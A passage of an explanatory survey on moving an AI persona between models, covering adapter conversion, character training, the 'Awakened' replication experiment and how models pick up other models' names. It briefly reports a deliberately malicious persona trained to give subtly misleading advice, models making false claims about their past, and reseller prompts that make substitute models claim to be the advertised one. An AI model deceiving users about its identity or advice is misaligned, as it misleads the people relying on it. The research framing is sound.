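The published projection also requires the source and target matrices to have the same shape. But Xia and colleagues converted adapters between models of different widths, so their code must include a step missing from the formulas.

They tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, using four multiple-choice benchmarks of school science and common sense. In the best case, a converted adapter raised Gemma's score on ARC-Challenge from 71.4% to 75.2%, higher than the 73.6% from an adapter trained on Gemma directly. On Qwen2.5-3B, converted adapters barely changed any of the four scores.

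According to the paper, converted adapters produced an average relative gain of 0.848%, close to the 0.976% from adapters trained directly on the target model. But averaging the 16 percentages in its main results table gives 0.67% for conversion and 1.32% for direct training, and two of the 16 results account for about four-fifths of the conversion total. By either calculation, the trained adapters improved these models so little that there was hardly any gain to transfer.

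*LoRA-X* (2025) avoids part of the difficulty by restricting the original adapter. Qualcomm's presentation of the method explains that training on the source model changes only the strengths of the patterns already in its weights:

ΔW_s = U_s ΔΣ V_sᵀ

The method keeps the adapter's update within directions that a closely related model is likely to share. It then measures how much the directions of each pair of source and target matrices overlap, and converts the adapter only where the overlap is high. It needs no data from the target model, but it cannot convert an ordinary adapter.

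Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, removed that restriction with a method called ProLoRA. It divides an ordinary update into a part that lies within the directions the source's weights use and a part that lies in the null space, the directions those weights ignore. It projects each part onto its counterpart in the target:

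ΔW_t = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW_used V_t V_tᵀ + N_t N_tᵀ ΔW_ignored M_t M_tᵀ

Here U_t and V_t hold the output and input directions that the target's weights use, and N_t and M_t hold the ones they do not use. A full-rank square matrix has no null space, so the formula again returns a copy.

Most of the evidence for ProLoRA comes from image generators. Farhadzadeh and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion XL to draw particular objects, then used ProLoRA to convert them for SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. On a measure of how closely the pictures matched the object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter, 0.475 with a copied adapter, 0.501 with a converted one and 0.539 with one trained directly on SSD-1B. Copying therefore achieved about 66% of the gain from direct training, and ProLoRA about 80%.

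ProLoRA's advantage was larger for an adapter that made every picture look like origami. The measured distance from the intended style was 0.239 with no adapter, 0.166 with the better of two copying methods and 0.025 with ProLoRA. The origami style is arguably more like a disposition than performance on a science quiz is, because it affects every picture whatever the subject. But the two image generators are closely related, and a visual style is very different from a habit of checking one's work.

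Farhadzadeh and colleagues also ran a small language test with two versions of TinyLlama. The task was to turn structured data into sentences, which were scored for overlap with reference texts. An adapter converted by projection scored 0.768 and a copied one 0.748, both close to the 0.769 of an adapter trained directly on the target. Neither this test nor the earlier one moved an adapter between model families.

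A user who wants to keep a persona for years would have to convert it more than once, and errors can accumulate, though they don't always. In Farhadzadeh and colleagues' image tests, converting through an intermediate model increased the distance to the origami style from 0.0025 to 0.0045 but barely changed the result for a painting style.

### The re-evaluation of direct copying

*On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared CrossLoRA and ProLoRA with simply copying the adapter. It used two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and a translation benchmark, WMT19, where the model has to write the answer itself. Copying adapters between related base models consistently did better than either method.

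The algebra above may explain this result. If two models share coordinates, the copied update is already roughly right, and a projection can only remove parts of it. If they don't, these projections don't convert the update from one model's coordinates to the other's. The result conflicts with the TinyLlama test, in which ProLoRA did slightly better than copying. For language models, the re-evaluation deserves more weight because it is broader and was not designed to introduce a new conversion method. It does not refute the image results, which concern a different kind of model.

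Multiple-choice ability survived copying fairly easily, but performance on text generation suffered substantially. Success also depended on how similar the source and target weights were. The finding that copying beats projection therefore applies to related models, and even there it shows only that copying was the best of the methods compared, so a copied adapter may still work less well than it did on its original model.

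Multiple-choice tests probably tolerate a damaged adapter because the correct answer only has to score higher than a few alternatives. When a model writes text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so mistakes can accumulate. If a converted adapter leads the model to choose a suitable token 99% of the time, and each choice is independent, the chance of a 200-token reply with no mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Many mistakes are harmless, but a model that scores well on ARC could still write noticeably worse replies.

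This matters for dispositions because most of them appear only in what a model writes. Tarn's rechecking requires the model to finish a calculation, go back to it, and correct the total if necessary. A test that compares the probabilities of four given answers would not show whether the model did this. Gu and colleagues' result on GSM8K, where models usually write out their reasoning, suggests that such behaviour may be lost in conversion, although their coding results show that not every kind of generation collapses.

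### Adding training on the target

Other methods correct conversion errors with some training on the target model. *LoRASuite* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) first computes a transfer matrix from the known weights of the old and new models. Like S and T, this matrix converts the update to the new model's coordinates.

The new model may have a different number of layers, so LoRASuite also has to decide which old layer corresponds to which new one. For this it uses centred kernel alignment, which compares how two layers represent the same inputs. If X and Y hold the two layers' activations for those inputs, with the average subtracted, the usual linear version is:

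CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scaling, so similar layers can score highly even when their coordinates differ. LoRASuite matches attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A short round of fine-tuning on task examples then stabilises the converted adapter.

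Li and colleagues report that the method scored an average of 1.4 points higher than full retraining on mathematics tasks for MiniCPM models, and 6.6 points higher for Qwen models. It took 78% less time and used 5.5 gigabytes less memory. It also consistently beat ordinary adapters trained on a similarly small scale, which suggests that the old adapter contributed something beyond the extra training.

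Chen and colleagues got a very different result when they applied LoRASuite's mapping to their film-tagging adapters. On the upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the converted adapter scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. Random choice among 15 tags would score about 7%. Fine-tuning the converted adapter on up to 100 labelled examples raised the score to 26.2%, still lower than a fresh adapter reached with the same training. The published code does not support this pair of models, so the researchers rebuilt the method from the paper's equations, and their mapping produced unusually large updates. The failure may therefore be partly due to their implementation, but it shows that a bad conversion can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter.

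New training can also start from an old adapter, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Farhadzadeh and colleagues found that a converted image adapter reached about the same quality after 250 training steps as a randomly initialised one did after 1,000. But when Chen and colleagues retrained adapters for the updated Qwen3-4B, those that started from the copied adapter were one point less accurate than those that started from the general film-tagging adapter. *GRAFT* (2026) also starts from another model's adapter, but its aim is to learn new tasks rather than to preserve old behaviour.

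Ramp Labs' *PorTAL* takes a more radical approach by making the adapter portable from the beginning. It is an undated report by a financial technology company on its own method. PorTAL represents each task as a list of 256 numbers. A small network turns that list into two thin matrices, Â and B̂, in a standard width that does not belong to any particular model. Two further matrices fit them to each base model:

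A = Â P_in  and  B = P_out B̂

The update is therefore P_out B̂ Â P_in. This has the same form as S ΔW_s T, but PorTAL learns the translation from examples instead of computing it from weights.

Ramp Labs trained the task lists and the shared network on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using 14 multiple-choice tasks. To move to a new model, they froze both and trained only the part specific to that model. They measured success by recovered lift:

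recovered lift = (converted − no adapter) / (trained on target − no adapter)

The recovered lift resembles the transfer fraction T, but it is measured against an adapter trained directly on the target, not against the source's behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 66.7% with no adapter, 79.5% with directly trained adapters and 79.2% with PorTAL, so PorTAL recovered about 98% of the lift. On Gemma 3 4B, which is from a different family, it recovered about 94%.

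Ramp Labs' own version of Cross-LoRA scored 68.5% on Qwen3-8B, a recovered lift of only 14%. Ramp Labs developed a competing method, and its version of Cross-LoRA aligned activations instead of following the published procedure exactly. The result still shows a problem with how some papers report accuracy, which is to divide the converted adapter's accuracy by the trained adapter's. That ratio is 86% here, but it would be 84% for the model with no adapter.

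PorTAL relies on labelled task data, which converting an adapter is supposed to make unnecessary. Ramp Labs fitted the new model's matrices on up to 2,000 labelled examples per task, from the same 14 tasks used for testing, so the matrices could have learned some of the tasks from scratch. But PorTAL reached the plateau of ordinary training with about 500 examples per task instead of 1,000, which suggests that the shared network helped. A stronger test would freeze a random, untrained shared network and fit the same matrices around it.

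| Method | Can it use an ordinary adapter? | Data for the target | Training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Yes, if the shapes match | None | None |
| Gu and colleagues' method | No, it changes the original training | None | None |
| Cross-LoRA | Yes | None | None |
| LoRA-X | No, it changes the original training | None | None |
| ProLoRA | Yes | None | None |
| LoRASuite | Yes | A small set of task examples | Brief fine-tuning |
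| PorTAL | No, it needs its own format | Hundreds of labelled examples per task | Fitting the model-specific part |

### What these tests measure

Nearly all the language-model results are scores for correct answers on science questions, arithmetic, code or translation. None of these studies converted an adapter for a persona, a refusal habit or a tendency to hedge, so they do not test whether conversion transfers a disposition. Film tagging comes closest because the tags depend on one person's preferences, but it is still a narrow task of choosing from a fixed list, with a recorded right answer.

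Task accuracy could overstate or understate how well a disposition transfers. A copied adapter might keep a model's score on ARC while ruining a habit that shows only in longer replies. But a general tendency might also be easier to move than a skill. A skill such as arithmetic may depend on many features working together, while a tendency to be brief might need only a rough push in one direction. The origami adapter is weak evidence that tendencies are easier to move, but nobody in these studies tried the equivalent with a language model.

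A useful experiment for Hollis would start with an adapter that reliably makes the source model recheck sums. Hollis would copy it to a related model, also convert it by one of the other methods, and measure T for rechecking on tasks absent from the adapter's training data. Along with the usual controls, the comparison should include an adapter trained directly on the target model.

Such an experiment could also show whether conversion carries over anything that the source's replies don't reveal. For film preferences, at least, working from the source's output was more reliable than copying the adapter's weights. Chen and colleagues' own method discards the old weights and trains a new adapter to reproduce the old model's predictions. This method lost 0.8 points on the same Qwen3-4B update where copying lost 7.2.

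## Retraining the disposition from the old model's conversations

Learning from the old model's output is easy with film tags because every answer comes from a fixed list. A persona has no such list, but conversations with the old model usually exist, and the retraining method uses them as training data.

### From conversations to an adapter

Hollis would first decide what the new model should keep, which would include Tarn's rechecking and dry manner but not last year's delivery charges. If the old model is still running, Hollis can have it write new conversations that show the chosen habits, with another model playing the customers. These should cover many kinds of task, because if Tarn rechecks only roof tile quotations in them, the new model may learn to recheck only those. A user who has only saved chats has to choose from those, and they will mostly cover that user's interests.

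Hollis would then remove the persona prompt. The old model may have written its replies under an instruction such as "You are Tarn. Recheck every sum." The training text keeps the customers' messages and Tarn's replies but drops that instruction. Training adjusts A and B to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far, yₜ is the next token of Tarn's reply, and p is the probability that the target gives to that token. Because x does not include the prompt, the loss is lowest when the target, without the prompt, gives each reply the same probability as the source gave it with the prompt.

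If the prompt stayed in the text, the target might learn to behave like Tarn only when it saw the prompt. AI Theory Deep Dives predicts this failure for logs that still contain persona instructions, but the prediction is untested. Training can tie a persona to a cue, as Berczi and colleagues did deliberately with their tagged Voldemort.

The loss weights all tokens equally. Suppose Tarn writes, "£412. Checked: 14 × £28 is £392, plus £20 delivery. Tarn." The name and the delivery charge each count as much as any one token of the rechecking. So the adapter will learn whatever makes the text easier to predict, including things Hollis did not mean to keep.

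Hollis also has to choose the number of epochs, or passes through the training text. With too many, the model gets better at reproducing the examples and worse at handling new ones. Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, trained adapters to make Llama, Mistral and Qwen models ask more questions, using up to 1,458 pairs of messages. The models predicted unseen text best after two or three epochs. That range is only a rough guide, because a model can predict text well without behaving like the persona.

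The last step is to test the target model without the persona prompt, on tasks that were not in the training text. If the prompt were included, it alone could produce a good result.

### Training from a written description

Hollis could also write a description of Tarn and train from that instead of the old conversations. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method for training a persona from a description. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, into each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. According to Lambert, a co-author, there was still very little public research on character training by mid-2026.

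The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Tarn's constitution might include "I recheck every total before I give it."

The second stage is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same prompts without it. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the teacher's "chosen" reply c relative to the student's "rejected" reply r:

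loss = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the model before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the paper's setting, making the chosen reply ten times as likely and the rejected reply a tenth as likely reduces the loss to 0.49. Maiya and colleagues added two further terms to keep training stable and help it generalise, and used adapters of rank 64.

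In the third stage, introspection, the student generates its own training text: 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about its character, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts for one epoch produces another rank-64 adapter, which the researchers merge with the earlier one.

The introspection stage made the personas more persistent. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the trained model answered "Tell me more", and a classifier tried to identify the persona from that second reply. The scores are F1, which combines two kinds of classification error and is 1 when there are none:

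| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A description contains only what its author noticed and could put into words. If Tarn always gives the cheaper option first and Hollis has never noticed, that habit will be in the old conversations but not in the constitution. The conversations may also contain mistakes that nobody would write into a constitution.

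The two approaches overlap because the students in *Open Character Training* learned partly from another model's replies, so the results also provide some evidence about transfer between model families. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Similar training text can evidently give different models similar leanings. However, a transfer fraction can't be calculated because there is no score for GLM in the loving role to use as the source.

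GLM is also a possible confounder. It wrote the chosen replies for every persona, so the students may have moved toward GLM's general habits as well as toward each constitution. To check this, one could train a student on GLM's replies without any constitution.

GLM also judged which replies were more coherent. It chose the trained model over the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. These figures may be too high, because GLM was the teacher for the trained models but not the prompted ones, and some judges favour their own students. The comparison between fully trained models and models that had only the distillation stage is more reliable, because GLM was the teacher for both. The fully trained models won 75% to 88% of the time.

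In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with another benevolent one. These drops are much larger than the standard errors of about 1.2 points, yet the paper reports no loss of ability except with the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for subtly misleading advice. Introspection can also put false statements into the training text. When asked to write its own biography, a nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

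Later work supports the main result on a smaller scale. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a replication on a personal blog, found that characters persisted without a system prompt, though reasoning declined slightly. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested each trained model on its own constitution and on those of the other models. Most models took on the intended values, but with side effects. *Persona cartography* modified the method to make adapters for the Big Five traits.

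Hollis could combine the two approaches by using Tarn's old replies as the chosen ones and the new model's own replies as the rejected ones. Training would then concentrate on what the two models do differently. None of these studies tried this with a retired model's conversations.

### From GPT-4o to Llama

The Awakened persona experiment used retraining twice, once to move the persona to a fresh copy of GPT-4o and once to move it to Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment comes from the same project as *The Artificial Self*.

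The experimenters first made the source model by training GPT-4o to support a persona taken from a Reddit prompt. They used 224 conversations in two rounds, about 636,000 tokens in all. In 124 of these, the persona talked to an appreciative user played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another 60 it discussed philosophical questions about AI, and in the remaining 40 it answered objections to AI identity.

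Sonnet then explained fine-tuning to the source, which had the Awakened prompt, and asked what a successor should preserve. Sonnet extracted a specification from the transcript, with 7 types of user, 10 topics, 10 essential behaviours, 16 vocabulary terms and 8 things to avoid. Sonnet wrote users' messages to fit this specification and the source wrote the replies, producing 50 conversations of six turns each. The experimenters trained an unmodified GPT-4o on these conversations for four epochs, then used them to fine-tune Llama through Tinker, a service that trains low-rank adapters.

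On the identity-rating test, the unprompted preference for the Awakened persona rose from −1.08 to +1.38 on GPT-4o, but only from +0.25 to +0.42 on Llama. Relative to the source's unprompted score of +0.88, the calculated transfer fractions are 1.26 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Llama.

Llama's T depends on the choice of reference. With the trained GPT-4o copy (+1.38) as the reference, it is 0.17/1.13, or about 0.15. The prompted source that wrote the text might be the best reference, but the experimenters did not publish its score.

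The published ratings show that the large change in the GPT-4o result came from the Awakened identity becoming more attractive after training, not from the alternatives becoming less so. The Awakened rating rose from −0.50 to +2.00, the top of the scale, while the average of the other six ratings barely moved, from +0.58 to +0.62.

The copy's lead over the source is much less certain. The source's Awakened rating was +1.50, and the two differed by a total of two steps on the five-point scale over four trials. The experimenters concluded that the persona's own specification had produced better training data than their own selection, but a two-step difference is too small to show that.

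Llama's result is weaker still, because chance differences in a few ratings could produce the entire effect. If one of the four Awakened ratings rises by one step, the score rises by 0.25, which is more than the observed change of 0.17. *Models differ in identity propensities*, which uses the same kind of test on 15 models, ran ten trials for each combination, but even ten would probably be too few for a change this small.

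The experimenters expected Llama to do worse because they trained it on replies in GPT-4o's style, which Llama would have been less likely to write itself. They could have tested this explanation by having Llama rewrite the replies in its own words before training, but they did not.

### What the persona prompt contributed

The post's headline is that replication works, that the source has difficulty telling its copy from itself, and that this holds for Llama too. The evidence for recognition comes from a second test. The source, with the Awakened prompt, wrote 50 questions, including philosophical challenges, everyday requests and attempts to talk it out of its identity. For each question it then had to pick its own reply from a pair:

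| Other model | Persona prompt on the other model | Source picked its own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | No | 50 of 50 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | Yes | 11 of 50 |
| The source itself | No | 48 of 50 |
| The source itself | Yes | 26 of 50 |
| Trained GPT-4o copy | No | 49 of 50 |
| Trained GPT-4o copy | Yes | 29 of 50 |
| Trained Llama copy | Yes | 26 of 50 |

With the prompt, the Llama copy scored 52%, the same as the source scored against itself. But a model can pass this test without a transfer. GPT-4o, given the same prompt and no training, passed for the original in 39 of 50 pairs.

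The test mainly detects whether the other model has the prompt. Without the prompt, the trained GPT-4o copy was about as easy to reject as an untrained GPT-4o. The source's own unprompted replies were also easy to reject, so this result does not show that the training failed. A fairer test would compare the unprompted copy with the unprompted source.

The recognition results omit the important control, untrained Llama with the Awakened prompt, as well as trained Llama without the prompt. It is therefore unclear from the 52% whether training on the 50 conversations contributed anything to Llama's imitation. The prompt might have been enough, since in Berczi and colleagues' tests a system prompt alone made the same Llama model adopt a different persona almost completely.

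The untrained GPT-4o result cannot fill this gap, because the effect of a prompt depends on the model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the common practice of loading an old agent's instructions and memories onto a new model without any training. They gave three open models the same description of a careful assistant and the same three short memories of resisting pressure to break rules, then tested them on 96 decisions across 12 regulated fields, in 5,760 runs.

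Every model said it would comply fully with the rules. Under pressure, the models in some pairs behaved differently from each other, while those in other pairs did not. The description and memories greatly increased compliance in one model and made a negligible difference in the other two. Kang and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so the test may not reflect what happens to memories that one model has accumulated over months. Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects also depend on wording. After they reworded the prompts, re-estimating the effects worked better than reusing the earlier estimates in all six pairs of models they tested.

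The score of 26 out of 50 is also imprecise. It is compatible with a true recognition rate from about 38% to 66%. The experimenters acknowledge that 5,000 questions would probably reveal some difference.

An average near 50% can also result from two opposing tendencies. The source might recognise its own reply to some questions but choose the other model's reply to others because it is more striking. Separate results for each type of question would help show whether this happened, but the published table combines them. They would also show whether the Llama copy kept the persona on everyday requests, which matter more for a disposition than identity questions do.

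### Exaggerated copies

In an earlier version of the recognition test, the experimenters asked the judge which reply seemed to come from an entity with the judge's own identity, and it chose the Llama copy 74% of the time. They took this as a sign that the judge preferred exaggerated versions of itself, so they added a warning to its instructions against favouring such replies. The Llama copy's share then fell to 48%.

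The warning was reasonable, but the experimenters wrote it after seeing the first result, so the new figure is not independent evidence of a faithful copy. A change in wording can move the score by 26 points, which is more than the difference in score between an excellent copy and one that the judge can usually identify.

The training data may have encouraged the new model to exaggerate the persona. The 50 conversations followed a specification of the persona's most characteristic topics, behaviours and vocabulary. A model trained only on such text has little chance to learn when the persona should not show these traits. If every training conversation shows Tarn rechecking something, the new model may recheck sums it has already rechecked.

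Counting would detect this better than asking a judge. For the Awakened persona, one could count how many times each of the 16 vocabulary terms appears per thousand words in replies from the source and the copy. For Tarn, Hollis could count rechecks per sum, including in replies where one recheck is enough. A value of T well above 1 would be a warning sign. Hollis could also include ordinary conversations in the training text, in roughly the same proportion as the old model had them.

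### Measuring behaviour and facts together

The Awakened experiment measured preferences and recognition. It did not test whether the trained models became more likely to claim a past they did not have, or whether their answers about the world became less accurate.

A useful pilot would train an adapter on one AI persona's logs, then report both behavioural displacement and factual confusion. Several of the small projects described here do part of this, but none does all of it.

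*Cognitive morphogenesis from digital trauma* comes closest to what many GPT-4o users wanted. It describes how a user extracted training data from a complete record of conversations with a persona called Atlas, then fine-tuned a model to run on consumer hardware. The local model displayed "immediate identity recognition", which the report treats as definitive proof. This is weak evidence, because it concerns only self-identification, and the training text presumably named Atlas many times. The report is a useful example of what people attempt, but it does not show how much of the persona transferred.

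Malíčková's experiment measures behaviour more clearly. She tested 18 difficult conversations in each of seven languages (126 cases) and counted how often a reply ended with a question mark. This measure can show displacement, but it is shallow because a model could score 100% by adding "What do you think?" to every reply. She also avoided large factual benchmarks, and her training text was a purpose-made set of conversations rather than the logs of an existing AI persona.

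*What am I if not an AI*, a small pilot on the factual side, questions Llama and Mistral models that deny being AI systems, apparently as a result of fine-tuning. Asked what sort of artificial being it was if not an AI, Llama described itself in every run as a cyborg, with a story about how it got its implants. Asked a slightly different question, it described itself as an android, almost always a female one. Mistral rejected the premise and continued to call itself Maria. The pilot shows that false claims about a model's past can change with the question, so a factual test should ask each question in several ways. It does not measure a transferred disposition.

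It should also record what the model says before training. *The Artificial Self* points out that models already occasionally mention physical actions they cannot have taken or personal experiences they cannot have had, so only an increase in such claims would count against the adapter.

Tests on facts about the world should track how often the model declines to answer, as well as how often it is wrong. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) examined models after adapter training on new facts. The original model had declined to answer 15% of the questions, but the trained models almost never declined. Some also gave the same few answers far too often. If Tarn used to say "I'd have to check that" and the new model always names a price, a test that counts only correct answers could miss the change.

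Such a test also needs more questions than a test of an obvious habit. Fifty conversations might be enough to show that rechecking has risen from 20% to 80%. But if false answers rise from 4% to 10%, there would be on average two in fifty questions before training and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, Hollis would need about 280 questions before training and another 280 after.

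## Names, writing style and opinions transfer separately

A target that gives the persona's name, as the local Atlas model did, may only have memorised it from the training text. A stricter test is to remove every name from the training text and then ask the target who it is. Several experiments in 2026 did this or separated a persona's name from its behaviour in another way.

### Models that already give the wrong name

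A model may call itself Claude before anyone has tried to transfer anything to it. Researchers sent 102 models 32 prompts each in English and Chinese, from "What is your name?" to a plain "hi", with no system prompt. Thirty-eight of the models identified themselves as a different model in at least one reply or reasoning trace. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did this 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

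A prompt can also override the name the weights would produce. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied resellers who advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a system prompt like one a reseller might use, every substitute identified itself as the advertised model. Tian concluded that the name a model gives is useless for catching a substitution.

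These mistakes have several possible causes. Web pages contain a lot of chatbot output, so a model can learn that AI assistants usually call themselves ChatGPT. Some developers may also have trained on the output of another company's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of using about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a transfer experiment, a model's claim to be Claude is therefore evidence of transfer only if the model makes it more often than a suitable control does.

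### Learning a name from text that never mentions it

An experiment in July 2026 tested whether training a model on another model's everyday answers also transfers the other model's name. The experimenters took 1,000 requests from No Robots, a public collection of requests with human-written answers, and had several models answer them. They left out requests that involved playing a chatbot and any request or answer that mentioned AI or named a model or its maker. They trained a rank-8 adapter on each set of answers, then asked each adapted model 22 questions about who it was, eight times each. As a control, they trained another adapter on the human answers.

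The clearest results came from the pretrained-only version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model. After training on human answers, it claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its replies (5 of 176). After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, it did so in 52.8% (93 of 176). If Sonnet 4 always names itself correctly, which the experimenters did not report, T is about 0.51. Training on answers from the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same effect (54.0%).

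OLMo claimed to be GPT in 25.6% of replies before any training, 45.5% after training on human answers, and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers. The increase after training on human answers occurred partly because OLMo had become more willing to name any model at all. With human answers as the control, the effect of GPT-4o's text was 25 points, rather than the 45 points suggested by a comparison with the untrained model. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on OLMo.

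After training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large Qwen model introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier release. Most of the trained models that named a version similarly gave an older, better-known member of the source's family, so the adapter had evidently not transferred the source's exact name. More likely, the target's original training data already contained Claude's writing and name together, and the adapter moved the target toward text that it associated with that name. This explanation fits the persona selection account.

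It also means the method would not work for every persona. No web page mentions Tarn, so replies without the name could not teach a new model to call itself Tarn. But if Tarn runs on a Claude model, a target trained on Tarn's replies might begin to call itself Claude, even after Hollis deleted every name from the text.

### Which models pick up the name

The experimenters trained nine pretrained-only models and found larger effects in those with more recent training text. Training on GPT-4o's answers significantly increased claims to be GPT in every model except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Claude's name transferred only to OLMo and later models, and Gemini's only to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Larger models also tended to show larger effects than smaller ones from the same family.

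The nine models also differ in size, developer and training text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the date. But searches of the public training texts give the explanation some independent support. OLMo-3's training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, and the model picked up GPT's name much more readily than DeepSeek's.

Hollis would probably start from an instruction-trained model, and the results for ten of these were much less consistent. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, only became more likely to claim to be GPT, and a model called Inkling responded only to Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest effects. The experimenters could compare both forms of two models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, and the pretrained-only form of each responded much more.

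Developers often train a model to give its own name, and this may suppress the transfer of another model's name. Among the instruction-trained models, only some Chinese ones strongly took on Claude's or Gemini's name. Those models might already have learned from Claude's or Gemini's output, or the other developers might have trained their models' own names more firmly. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the developers have not published the training histories.

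The experimenters trained each adapter once and used the same learning rate throughout. A rise of 50 points is much too large to be a chance difference between answers, but smaller differences between models may not be reliable. All the adapters had rank 8, as in the disputed subliminal learning results, so repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning would be useful.

### Removing the style

The experimenters next asked whether the writing style or the content of the answers was responsible. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech, without formatting. For example, an answer that had listed cities under a bold heading for each country then contained lines such as "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro." They used the rewritten answers to train the three instruction-trained models that had responded most to the originals.

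Nearly all the effect disappeared in two of the three models, but DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 of its original 66 points. Style therefore seems to be the main cause in some models, while DeepSeek may also respond to what an answer includes or how it approaches a request.

The test does not isolate style, because rewriting the text in caveman style also simplifies the content and replaces Claude's word choices with GPT-4.1-mini's. The effect might have disappeared because the text no longer resembled Claude's or because Claude had not written the final version.

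### Who wrote the text and whom it resembles

Text that Claude writes normally is also in Claude's style, so when a target model trained on it claims to be Claude, it is unclear whether the style or some subtler trace of the writer is responsible. A follow-up in August 2026 separated the two by having models imitate one another. For example, a target trained on text that Gemini wrote in Claude's style should become more likely to call itself Claude if it learns the name from the style, or Gemini if it responds to subtler traces of the writer.

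The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as writers. They had each model imitate each of the others, either by telling it to answer as if it were that model or by showing it three of that model's answers, unattributed, to copy. Six pairings, two methods and three target models gave 36 training runs. The targets were DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and a pretrained-only Qwen3.5-35B. Each run used 1,000 answers to the same requests and a rank-8 adapter, as in the earlier experiment.

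To check the imitation, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the three writers produced an answer. It was right 82.1% of the time on the writers' ordinary answers. The probability it assigned to the imitated model rose by 6.2 points when the instruction gave only that model's name and by 21.2 points when the writer saw examples. The trained targets picked up most of this change. On 100 new requests, their writing moved an average of 10.6 points toward the imitated model.

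Training on a writer's imitations of another model raised the targets' claims to be that model by only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2) compared with training on the same writer's ordinary answers. Their claims to be the actual writer remained 17.7 points above the human control. Using examples instead of a name produced much better imitation but no larger change in the targets' claims. How much a target's writing changed did not predict how much the name it claimed changed.

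The strongest case, in which Gemini imitated GPT from examples, had three runs per target with different random seeds, while most other combinations had only one. In this case, the targets' writing moved 30.5 points toward GPT, but their claims to be GPT changed by −2.5 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 1.4.

This is good evidence that a target can learn detectable features of a model's writing without learning to use its name. It is weaker evidence that the text's author determines the name regardless of style, because the imitation was incomplete. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still gave the actual writer the highest probability for the target's writing. If a target takes the name of whichever model the text most resembles, a partial shift in style could leave that name unchanged. An imitation good enough for the classifier to prefer the imitated model would test this.

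How often a trained model claims to be the writer of its training answers also needs careful interpretation. Training on human answers made GPT-OSS and DeepSeek much less likely to give their own names, and training on other models' answers had a smaller effect. If GPT-OSS claims to be GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than after training on human answers, it may only have kept more of its original identity. The researchers therefore relied mainly on comparisons between two sets of answers by the same writer.

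DeepSeek was again a partial exception. When Gemini answered as Claude, the balance of DeepSeek's claims moved 28.4 points from Gemini toward Claude. With anonymous examples, the writing moved further toward Claude, but the balance of claims moved only 15.9 points. DeepSeek may respond to features of Claude's answers that Gemini can reproduce but the classifier does not detect. This result depends on a small number of runs.

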